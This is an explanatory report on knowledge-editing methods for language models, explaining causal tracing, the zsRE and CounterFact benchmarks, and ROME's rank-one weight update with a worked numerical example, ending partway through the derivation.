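# Knowledge editing methods from university labs: how ROME, MEMIT and MEND work, and how they held up on larger models

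## The editing problem, the models and the laboratories

Knowledge editing means changing the answer a trained language model gives about one chosen fact, without training the model again. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and it picks up facts during training. After enough sentences about Seattle, for example, it correctly completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The fact is implicit in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets, so nobody can simply look it up and overwrite it as they could in a database. From 2020 onwards, several research groups, most of them at universities, built methods that try to edit such facts.

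A common reason to edit a model is that facts change. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained in 2019 that is still more likely to name Theresa May than Boris Johnson as British prime minister after Johnson has taken office. Other answers are wrong from the start. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) set out to correct a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Retraining could fix either mistake, but it takes far too much computation to be worthwhile for one fact. A lookup table that intercepts the question takes little computation, but *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) explains that it fails when the question is paraphrased, because it matches only the exact wording.

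Researchers also use editing to study how models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented their editor in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* mainly as a tool for this purpose, and said it was not a practical way to train a model at scale. Researchers who think they know where a model stores a fact can change it there and check whether the model's answers change to match. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the same group (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) hoped that a better understanding of network internals would lead to better ways to edit, control and audit models. That hope connects the work to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

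### Why fine-tuning on one example fails

The obvious way to change a model's answer is fine-tuning, which is ordinary training continued on new examples. It computes how the error on an example would change with each weight (the gradient), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. With a single example, any weight change that produces the wanted answer reduces the error. Nothing in the procedure favours a change that carries over to other wordings or preserves other facts that depend on the same weights.

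De Cao and colleagues measured the problem in two small models, a question-answering system and a fact-checker that labels claims true or false. Fine-tuning all layers of the question-answering model changed the target answer every time but preserved only 67.55% of its other answers. Fine-tuning just the first layer of the fact-checker preserved 99.44% of its other verdicts, but only 42.24% of paraphrases of the edited claim took on the new verdict.

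Keeping the weight changes small is a poor way to protect a model's other answers, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. When De Cao and colleagues trained their own editor under a limit on the size of the weight change, it preserved fewer than half of the other answers on both tasks. When they instead limited how far the output probabilities moved on other inputs, it preserved about 98%.

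Fine-tuning sometimes works, though. On T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, Mitchell and colleagues measured 87% success for plain fine-tuning and 89% for their own method, averaged over edited questions and rephrasings, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. They suspected that the model had not finished learning the question-answering task, so each edit also served as useful extra training. The case for special editing methods is strongest for models that generate free text, which most of the later work used.

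### The parts of a transformer

All the language models in this story are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL, 28 in GPT-J. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

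hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, aₗ is the output of attention and mₗ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens (only earlier ones in GPT-style models), while the MLP layer works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. In the Space Needle prompt the final token is "of", so whatever the model retrieves about the Space Needle while processing the name has to reach "of" through attention.

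The MLP layer consists mainly of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

m = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The input x is a rescaled version of the token's current state. The first matrix, W₁, expands it, σ suppresses most of the negative entries, and the second matrix, W₂, brings the result back to the original length. In BERT-base, a small Google model, the vector goes from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back to 768.

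In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) treated this layer as a memory, building on earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues. In their view, each of the 3,072 intermediate values (neurons) measures how well the input matches a pattern and sets how much of a corresponding vector from W₂ goes into the output. The pattern acts as a key and the vector as the value stored under it. Most of the editors in this report change MLP matrices, and the best-known ones change only W₂.

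### What counts as a good edit

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. The edit can succeed or fail in several ways.

*Efficacy*, the minimum requirement, means that the prompt used for the edit, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", now yields Paris. *Generalization* means that rewordings, such as "Which city is home to the Space Needle?", also yield Paris. *Specificity* means that answers that should not change stay the same, so the model still places Pike Place Market in Seattle. A model that placed every landmark in Paris would score perfectly on efficacy and generalization, so neither score means much without the specificity score.

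*Portability* is the extent to which an edit also changes the model's answers about what follows from the new fact. If the Space Needle is in Paris, for example, then it is in France, and visitors pay for the lift in euros. The early benchmarks did not score portability directly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their own evaluation, which did not check whether a model edited to name Boris Johnson as prime minister would still describe him as a private citizen.

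Papers use different names for the same measures. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, note that efficacy is also called reliability, specificity is also called locality, and generalization is also called generality or paraphrase. Some papers also measure fluency, because a damaged model may repeat the new object over and over instead of writing sentences.

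### The two standard tests

The older test is zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction. Omer Levy and colleagues published it in 2017 as a question-answering dataset with several phrasings for each relation. De Cao and colleagues turned it into an editing test. For each question, they chose one of the model's runner-up answers as the new target and produced extra rephrasings by machine-translating the question into another language and back. The targets are therefore plausible but often false. For example, one record gives Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace as Addis Ababa, but she was born in Berkeley, California.

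Meng and colleagues used a version of the dataset with true answers. A typical record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a clumsy rephrasing of the question, and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. An edit counts as effective if it makes the desired answer the model's most probable output.

That unrelated question is zsRE's weak point. It is drawn at random from the dataset, so even a clumsy edit rarely changes the model's answer. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly, and after editing with any of seven methods it still answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly. The group concluded that zsRE is a poor measure of damage, which tends to affect closely related subjects.

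CounterFact, a dataset for testing knowledge edits, contains 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to insert into the model, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow rather than Ankara. Each record includes two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original object. For Gazi University, these subjects include the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, whose headquarters should remain in Ankara after the edit. Further prompts have the model write freely about the subject, to test fluency and consistency. False facts are a harder test than true ones because the model initially gives the new object a low probability.

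CounterFact's main scores compare the probabilities of the old and new objects. An edit succeeds if the new object has become more probable than the old one, and a neighbourhood prompt passes if the old object is still more probable. This standard is looser than zsRE's. If the edited model gives Paris 3%, Seattle 2% and a third city 40%, the Space Needle edit counts as a success, although the model would most likely name the third city. CounterFact also reports the average gap between the two probabilities, which helps, but the headline percentages in the editing literature usually come from the simple comparison. An overall score takes the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, so a low score on any one of them greatly lowers the result.

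On specificity the new test is far more sensitive. Plain fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL had moved the zsRE specificity score by a single point. On CounterFact it cut specificity from 78.1% to 40.4%. On the larger GPT-J the trade-off was stark:

| GPT-J on CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
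| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

Plain fine-tuning changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects as well as the edited one. Limiting how much the weights could change protected the neighbouring subjects, but the edit then failed on more than half of the paraphrased prompts.

### The line of methods

Mazzia and colleagues credit the concept to Sinitsin and colleagues, at the Russian technology company Yandex and the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Their method, Editable Training, prepares a network during its original training so that a few gradient steps can later correct a mistake with little damage elsewhere. They tested it on image classification and machine translation, and treated each correction as a separate event. Later groups widened the task to batch editing, which writes many facts in one update, and sequential editing, which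 writes them one after another into the same model.

Two papers from April 2021 extended the editing problem to factual knowledge. De Cao and colleagues, at Amsterdam and Edinburgh, built KnowledgeEditor, a small network trained to turn a requested correction into a weight change for a larger model. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft Research, looked for individual neurons that express a fact and found about four per fact in BERT-base. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. As a case study, they edited facts by directly changing the corresponding parameters.

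The two papers pointed to different parts of the model. Dai and colleagues found most of the neurons they identified in the topmost layers. KnowledgeEditor, which could select which weights to change, mostly altered those that control attention. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed, but they show how unsettled the location of facts was before anyone traced it in GPT models.

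The three methods this report focuses on came next. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), from Stanford in 2021, trains small editor networks to transform the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted update. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method from MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel, writes one fact into one MLP layer. MEMIT, from the same institutions later that year, spreads thousands of facts over several layers.

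Early editing methods already had trouble with larger models. In Mitchell and colleagues' comparison, KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 98% of edits to BART-base, a model of 139 million parameters, but on only 4% of edits to T5-XXL. These were a competitor's tests, but they used De Cao and colleagues' own code with minor changes, and the gap is probably too wide for tuning alone to explain. Editable Training needed so much memory that the Stanford group could not run it on their largest models.

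### Model sizes, hardware and money

The main test models for ROME and MEMIT were GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the groups also edited larger models, which descriptions of this research often leave out. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, or individual weights.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Main editing tests, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Google | 110 million | KnowledgeEditor, Knowledge Neurons, MEND |
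| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | ROME |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | MEND, ROME, MEMIT |
| T5-XXL | Google | 11 billion | MEND |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 20 billion | MEMIT |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | None |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | None |

GPT-3, from 2020, and PaLM, from 2022, were frontier models of the same period. GPT-J was about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3, and GPT-NeoX was about a ninth. Mitchell and colleagues argued, from experiments with slimmed-down versions of MEND, that variants of it would probably scale to hundreds of billions of parameters, but they had no model of that size to test them on.

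The reason was access as much as cost. These methods all have to read a model's hidden states or gradients and then change its weights, which is impossible through a service that returns only text. OpenAI and Google did not release the weights of GPT-3 and PaLM, but EleutherAI, a grassroots research collective, published those of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Without them, the ROME and MEMIT experiments would have had to stop at GPT-2 XL or use a different kind of model.

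The hardware was modest. The Stanford group trained each MEND editor on a single graphics card, in less than a day even for T5-XXL. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds. Meng and colleagues ran MEMIT on workstations with 48-gigabyte Nvidia A6000 cards. GPT-J fitted on one card, and GPT-NeoX needed at least two.

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker concerned about advanced AI, supported both ROME and MEMIT through an AI alignment grant. The Israel Science Foundation also funded both projects, and ROME received further support from two programmes of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

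## Causal tracing: how facts were located in the middle layers

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for facts in a GPT-style model, which neither of the two fact-editing papers of April 2021 had done. They corrupted the subject of a sentence so that the model could no longer produce the answer, then restored one internal state at a time to its original value to see which ones brought the answer back. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Jesse Vig and colleagues had used it in 2020 to study gender bias in language models.

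### Three runs of one sentence

GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times.

In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt unchanged and save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, leaving the rest of the prompt intact. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's ordinary token vectors, which is usually enough to make "Space Needle" unrecognisable. In the third run, they start with the same noisy prompt but replace the hidden state at one chosen token and layer with its saved clean value, then let the later layers compute from the result.

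Two differences in probability summarize the result:

TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

IE = P\*(o, with h restored) − P\*(o)

Here o is the correct answer, P(o) is its probability in the clean run and P\*(o) is its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers that probability. The indirect effect (IE) is how much the probability rises again when the researchers restore the single state h. They repeat the third run for every token and layer, then average the indirect effects over many facts to make a map. These effects need not add up to the total, because a token's states in neighboring layers, such as 15 and 16, carry much of the same information.

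### The numbers for GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. To find them, they had the model continue prompts built from CounterFact and kept cases in which it named the right object before any other capitalized word. Even on these facts, the right answer's probability averaged only 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject reduced this to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.5 percentage points. The remaining probability presumably came from the rest of the sentence, since "is in downtown" already suggests a large city.

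Restoring one hidden state at the subject's last token, around layer 15 of 48, raised the average probability from 8.47% to 15.0%, a gain of about 6.5 points. This does not quite match the paper's main text, which gives the average indirect effect of that state as 8.7 points. On either figure, restoring this single vector recovered between a third and a half of the lost probability.

When they picked the best layer separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%. Picking the best of 48 results inflates the average somewhat, but the gap also suggests that the decisive layer varies by fact.

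The map showed strong effects in two places. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This was expected, because the model's answer is computed from the final state there, so restoring that state restores the answer completely. The other, which the group called the early site, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. At that token the model has processed "Space Needle" but not yet "is in downtown", so the hidden state cannot depend on what the sentence will ask.

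### Separating the MLP layers from attention

Attention and the MLP layers both add to the hidden state, so restoring it doesn't show which of them supplied the answer. The group therefore restored their outputs separately, but restoring either output at a single layer generally had a negligible effect. They took this to mean that the decisive information builds up over several layers, and from then on restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

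With these ten-layer windows, the average indirect effect of the MLP outputs at the subject's last token peaked at 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17. This figure measures the effect of restoring a fifth of the network at a time, not layer 17 alone. Attention at the same token reached only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring it around layer 32 raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%.

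The researchers also tested whether the MLP layers were necessary. They again restored a clean hidden state at the subject's last token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values so that later MLP layers could not respond to the repair. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring one higher up kept most of its effect. This suggests that a low-layer state identifies the subject but the middle MLP layers must still retrieve the facts about it, whereas a higher-layer state already contains the result. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such transition. This is better evidence than the size of the peaks because it separates the lookup's input from its output.

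### The localization claim and its exceptions

From these results Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism. A middle MLP layer takes in a vector that stands for the subject and returns a vector of properties the model has memorized about it. Several layers add their contributions together, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it. The localization claim has three parts:

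- the recall of a fact happens in the MLP modules;
- it happens in a particular range of middle layers;
- it happens while the model processes the last token of the subject.

Meng et al., who developed ROME, also conjectured that the order of the middle layers does not matter, so any of them could store any fact equally well. They drew on an earlier finding that swapping transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little.

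Tracing measures activations, the temporary values a model computes while processing one prompt. The group had to infer that the weights of the same layers store the fact, and they tested this inference by using ROME to rewrite the weights of a single layer.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" includes exceptions to the pattern that the last token of the subject's name is decisive. When GPT-2 XL correctly gave Tokyo as the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive states were at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. In one low-confidence case, no part of a musician's name was decisive, and the model's answer that he played the piano apparently came from the word "performing" in the prompt.

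The first two cases barely weaken the claim, because they only move the lookup to the most informative word of the name. "Madame" is a bigger problem, because the model could predict a French city from the French title without any stored information about this woman. Causal tracing finds the states that drive an answer whether the model retrieves it from storage or infers it from a clue, so an average over 1,000 facts mixes the two.

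### The same test on other models

The original paper's appendix repeats the traces on GPT-2 Medium and Large, with 334 and 774 million parameters, and on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. All four had an early site at the subject's last token with a large MLP contribution, although the peak layer varied. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also had a more visible attention effect in the first layers at that token. The appendix offers two explanations. Attention may store more of the facts in these models, or a model with fewer layers may have to gather the words of a name within one or two layers. The second explanation fits GPT-J, which has 28 layers, better than GPT-NeoX, which has 44, almost as many as GPT-2 XL's 48.

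Later work found that models differed mainly in the role of early attention. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models, using 100 facts that each model completed correctly. GPT models and Meta's Llama matched the original pattern. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the early attention layers had the larger effect. The same was true of a DeepSeek model, but it is a retrained Qwen rather than a separate architecture.

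The severing test did not support this. Freezing early attention in the Qwen models barely reduced the effect, even at the layer where it was most concentrated. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing fails to suppress attention properly and switched to a knockout test. They set the attention or MLP updates to zero over five consecutive layers at the subject's last token, then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next words were still related to the subject. By that measure, early attention mattered more than the MLP layers in Qwen. This result deserves some caution because they switched tests after the first gave a contrary result, and the new test counts related words rather than checking for the right answer.

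Other groups traced newer models in 2026, often to choose layers for editing. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, reproduced the traces on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model. Severing the MLP layers and severing attention differed most at layers 3 to 10. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, traced three model families before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One of the three was OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public. They expressed each effect as a share of the probability that the noise had destroyed:

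| Model | Layers | Peak before instruction tuning | Peak after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | layer 11 (34% recovered) | layer 12 (31%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | layer 4 (28%) | layer 4 (34%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | layer 8 (83%) | layer 14 (111%) |

The subject's last token was an effective site for restoration in all six models, but a peak at layer 4 of 32 is hardly in the middle layers. Instruction tuning barely moved the peak in OLMo and Llama but shifted it from layer 8 to layer 14 in Qwen3. The Qwen3 shift is less dramatic than it looks, because layer 14 already recovered 70% of the lost probability before tuning and layer 8 still recovered 81% afterward. Tuning changed the relative strength of the layers within a broad range that was already effective.

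The samples are also small. Kwon and colleagues started with 100 prompts per model and kept only those where the noise lowered the right answer's probability by more than one percentage point, which left between 41 and 62. This rule makes an average of ratios fragile, because a two-point drop counts as much as a fifty-point one. That may partly explain why Qwen3 appears to recover more than it lost. Because they restored whole hidden states, their traces can't show whether attention or the MLP layers are responsible for recalling facts in Qwen.

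*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) offers some evidence on that point. It compares GPT-style models, which process text only from left to right, with diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps using the words on both sides. In a left-to-right model, the last subject token is a natural place to assemble a fact because it is the first point at which the whole name is available. That reason doesn't apply to diffusion models, yet the two tested, LLaDA and Dream, had the same early site as the ordinary models paired with them, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The MLP layers carried most of the effect in all four. Qwen2.5 and Dream, which was built from Qwen2.5's weights, also had a secondary early attention effect. Park and Jo therefore agree with Choe and colleagues that Qwen's early attention is unusual, but disagree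 about whether it outweighs the MLP layers.

The diffusion models' peaks were weaker. Within each model, the facts predicted with the most confidence had the highest peaks, so Park and Jo checked whether lower confidence explained the difference. Among facts of similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% of Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Recall in the diffusion models seems to happen in the same place but to spread over more layers and tokens.

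The peak also depends on the kind of knowledge. The original experiments covered only simple associations between a subject and an object. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each written as a formula, a description in words and a worked numerical example. The strongest effects were again at the last subject token. In GPT-J, they peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, but at layers 13 to 15 for worked examples. Two Qwen models and Llama-3-8B had a similar split. A worked example requires arithmetic as well as recall, so the later peak may mark where the model calculates rather than a second stored copy of the rule.

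### Noise, windows and wording

All of these maps depend on how the researchers corrupt the subject. Meng and colleagues tried drawing the noise from other distributions and corrupting the token after the subject as well. The pattern held, although some effects were smaller. Noise with a third of the usual standard deviation corrupted the subject too little for any effect to be measured. But every variant still used random noise, which produces vectors that correspond to no word and never occurred in training.

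In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted prompts by swapping the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise. (Activation patching is another name for the general technique.) Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example, left an ordinary sentence with a different answer. On 145 pairs of prompts, with five-layer windows, noise produced the familiar MLP peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

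The two kinds of damage measure somewhat different things. After a swap to the Colosseum, the model still has the information that the sentence is about a famous European landmark, so a repair only has to supply what distinguishes one landmark from the other, whereas after noise it has to supply everything. Some drop in the peak is therefore expected and doesn't by itself refute the claim.

Zhang and Nanda worried, more basically, that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. They found tentative evidence of this in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out which of two people received an object. Under noise, one attention head that earlier work had found helpful seemed to hurt performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They recommended swapping subjects instead of adding noise, but did not call the results from noise illusory. On some arithmetic tasks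 in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) followed that recommendation in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, which mainly studied Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent network with neither attention nor MLP layers. Using swapped subjects and 400 facts, they found the same two sites: early to middle layers at the subject's last token, and late layers at the end of the prompt. No component of Mamba worked mainly at the early site, so the second and third parts of the localization claim carried over while the first had no clear counterpart. In the same test on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, the MLP outputs had their effect at the early site and not at the late one. This matters for the dispute about noise because the MLP result held with swapped subjects in at least one transformer.

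Window size also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers together made the effect look more concentrated than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. The original MLP peak came from ten-layer windows, which cover about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. Park and Jo also used ten layers, roughly a third of the models they studied. A peak from windows this wide supports a claim about a region of the network, but is weak evidence about any single layer in it.

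The wording of the prompt can move the peak too. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, presented a graphical tool for inspecting edits and used it to trace a few facts in GPT-2 XL under several phrasings:

| Prompt | Answer | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
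| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

The location that the trace identifies depends on words that come after the subject, which would be odd if the trace had located a stored fact. In a left-to-right model, those words cannot affect the states at the subject's last token, only what later layers do with those states. The peak therefore reflects both where the subject's information arises and how later layers use it, given the rest of the prompt.

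Benz and colleagues give layers for different phrasings of only these two facts, though they mention similar patterns in others and say that firm conclusions would need a deeper study. The peaks for the two landmarks fall between layers 12 and 20, inside the region that Meng and colleagues had identified, but a trace of another fact, Elon Musk's birthplace, pointed to layer 7. Shifts in the peak within the middle layers are compatible with the conjecture that these layers are interchangeable, but they make it harder to use a trace to choose a single layer to edit. Whether the traced layer is a good one to edit is a separate question.

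## ROME: writing one fact with a rank-one update

ROME changes a fact by editing one weight matrix in a middle MLP layer identified by causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had inferred that the weights in these layers store facts. If they do, and if a layer works like a lookup table, then a new entry placing the Space Needle in Paris should make the model give that location however the prompt is phrased, while still placing Pike Place Market in Seattle.

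### A matrix as a memory

ROME edits W, the second of the MLP layer's two weight matrices. In GPT-2 XL, W takes an input of 6,400 numbers, one for each neuron, and outputs 1,600. ROME treats the input as a key, k, that represents the subject, and the output as a value, v, that represents the information the model stores about the subject. Multiplying W by k is then a lookup, written Wk = v.

One matrix can hold many such pairs. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, explain this with the simplest case, in which every key has length one and all the keys are at right angles to each other. Multiplying each value (a column) by its key (a row) gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices:

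W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁ because k₁ doesn't overlap with the other keys, so their terms are zero. A matrix with N columns can hold N pairs this way without error. In a real network the keys overlap, since similar things produce similar activations. Teuvo Kohonen had observed decades earlier that a matrix can still store more than N pairs approximately if W minimizes the total squared error.

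Approximate answers are often good enough in a language model, because the right word only has to score higher than the others. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports experiments in which the capacity of a square matrix grew almost in proportion to its number of weights and far exceeded its number of columns.

Mor Geva and colleagues had proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that memory works neuron by neuron. In ROME the key is instead the activity of all the neurons together, so a fact need not belong to any particular neuron. Meng and colleagues describe individual memories as "rank-one slices of parameter space".

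Later theory partly supports the general picture. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that any MLP is exactly equal to a memory built from its own inputs and outputs, once the keys are corrected for their covariance (how strongly their entries vary together). But the proof holds for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, so it doesn't show that a trained layer's entries are facts. For a more direct test, they took a one-layer transformer that stored which author wrote which book and replaced its MLP with one that stored a revised list. With a tenth of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a combined measure of efficacy, generalization and specificity. However, they had designed that transformer to keep its facts in the MLP, and GPT-2 XL was not designed that way.

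### Finding the key and the value

The first step is to find the key. ROME runs text that ends with the subject's name through the model and records the activations entering W at the name's last token. These depend partly on the words before the name, so ROME averages them over several texts:

k = average of k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject and each xⱼ is a short random passage generated by the model. The main text of the ROME paper gives 50 passages of two to ten tokens, but its appendix gives 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The number hardly matters as long as there are some, since the overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL stayed at 89.2 with 60 passages but fell to 86.1 with none.

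The value is harder to find, because nobody knows how to write "located in Paris" as a vector. ROME searches for it. It leaves all the weights alone, replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce this loss:

loss(z) = average of −log P(new object | xⱼ + prompt) + drift penalty

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to complete the edit prompt with "Paris". The penalty uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" with and without the change. It discourages values that would make the model treat the Space Needle as a different kind of thing, a side effect that Meng and colleagues call essence drift. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the final z becomes v.

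ROME needs the penalty because its key represents the Space Needle and contains nothing about location. The new value replaces everything this layer returns about the Space Needle, which may include its height or its architect. The penalty protects only part of that information because it uses a single prompt about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. CounterFact's specificity score doesn't measure damage to the rest, because its neighbourhood prompts are all about other subjects.

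The penalty does not prevent all drift. After an edit naming Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated one sample in which Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J, given the same edit, still described it as a game.

### Inserting the pair

The last step changes the weights. The new matrix, W′, has to return exactly v for the key k, and it should change the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible. Let the columns of a matrix K be a large sample of ordinary keys, and let D = W′ − W be the matrix to add. The problem is then:

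minimize ‖DK‖² subject to Dk = v − Wk

The standard method for minimizing under an exact constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives a condition with an unknown column vector L:

D(KKᵀ) = Lkᵀ

Write C for KKᵀ, the (uncentred) covariance of the ordinary keys. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives D = L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so that

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this back into the constraint determines L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

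The numerator, v − Wk, is the gap between the target value and the layer's current output for k. The vector C⁻¹k determines which inputs the change affects. C is large in directions that are common among ordinary keys, so its inverse shrinks the part of k that many other keys share and leaves more of what is specific to the subject. Dividing by the scalar denominator makes the edited layer return exactly v for k.

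Meng and colleagues derived the same formula slightly differently. They assumed that W was already the best least-squares fit to all the pairs it stored, then looked for the best fit that also included the new pair. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that W is such a fit, but the formula doesn't need this assumption if the aim is only to preserve the layer's existing outputs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) restates ROME's objective this way.

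The formula contains none of the old values, so ROME needs no list of the facts already in the layer. It needs only C, which the group estimated from 100,000 keys recorded at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. The group could save C and reuse it for every later edit to that layer.

The update has rank one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row vector, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. In GPT-2 XL, two vectors with 8,000 numbers in total determine the changes to about 10 million weights.

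The rule came from work on image generation. Bau and colleagues had used it to edit image generators to draw treetops in place of the tops of church towers and to put hats on horses. The layers they edited included further nonlinear steps, so they used the formula only for the direction C⁻¹k and found L by optimization. In a transformer's MLP, no nonlinear step follows W, so ROME can calculate L directly.

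### A small example

Suppose keys and values each have two numbers, and W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The ordinary keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should make the key k = (1, 1) return v = (1, 3).

- The gap is v − Wk = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2).
- The direction is C⁻¹k = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1).
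- The denominator is 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
- So L = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6).

The added matrix L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6), which makes the rows of W′ (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6). Multiplying W′ by (1, 1) gives (1, 3), as required. The table compares this with an update that ignores C and uses k itself as the direction:

| Key | Output before | Output after, using C | Output after, ignoring C |
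|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 2) |

Both updates write the new pair exactly. Using C lowers the disturbance to the common key from 1.0 to 0.4 but raises the disturbance to the rare key from 1.0 to 1.6. Over the five ordinary keys, the total squared disturbance falls from 5 to 3.2.

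For any other key x, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀx) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

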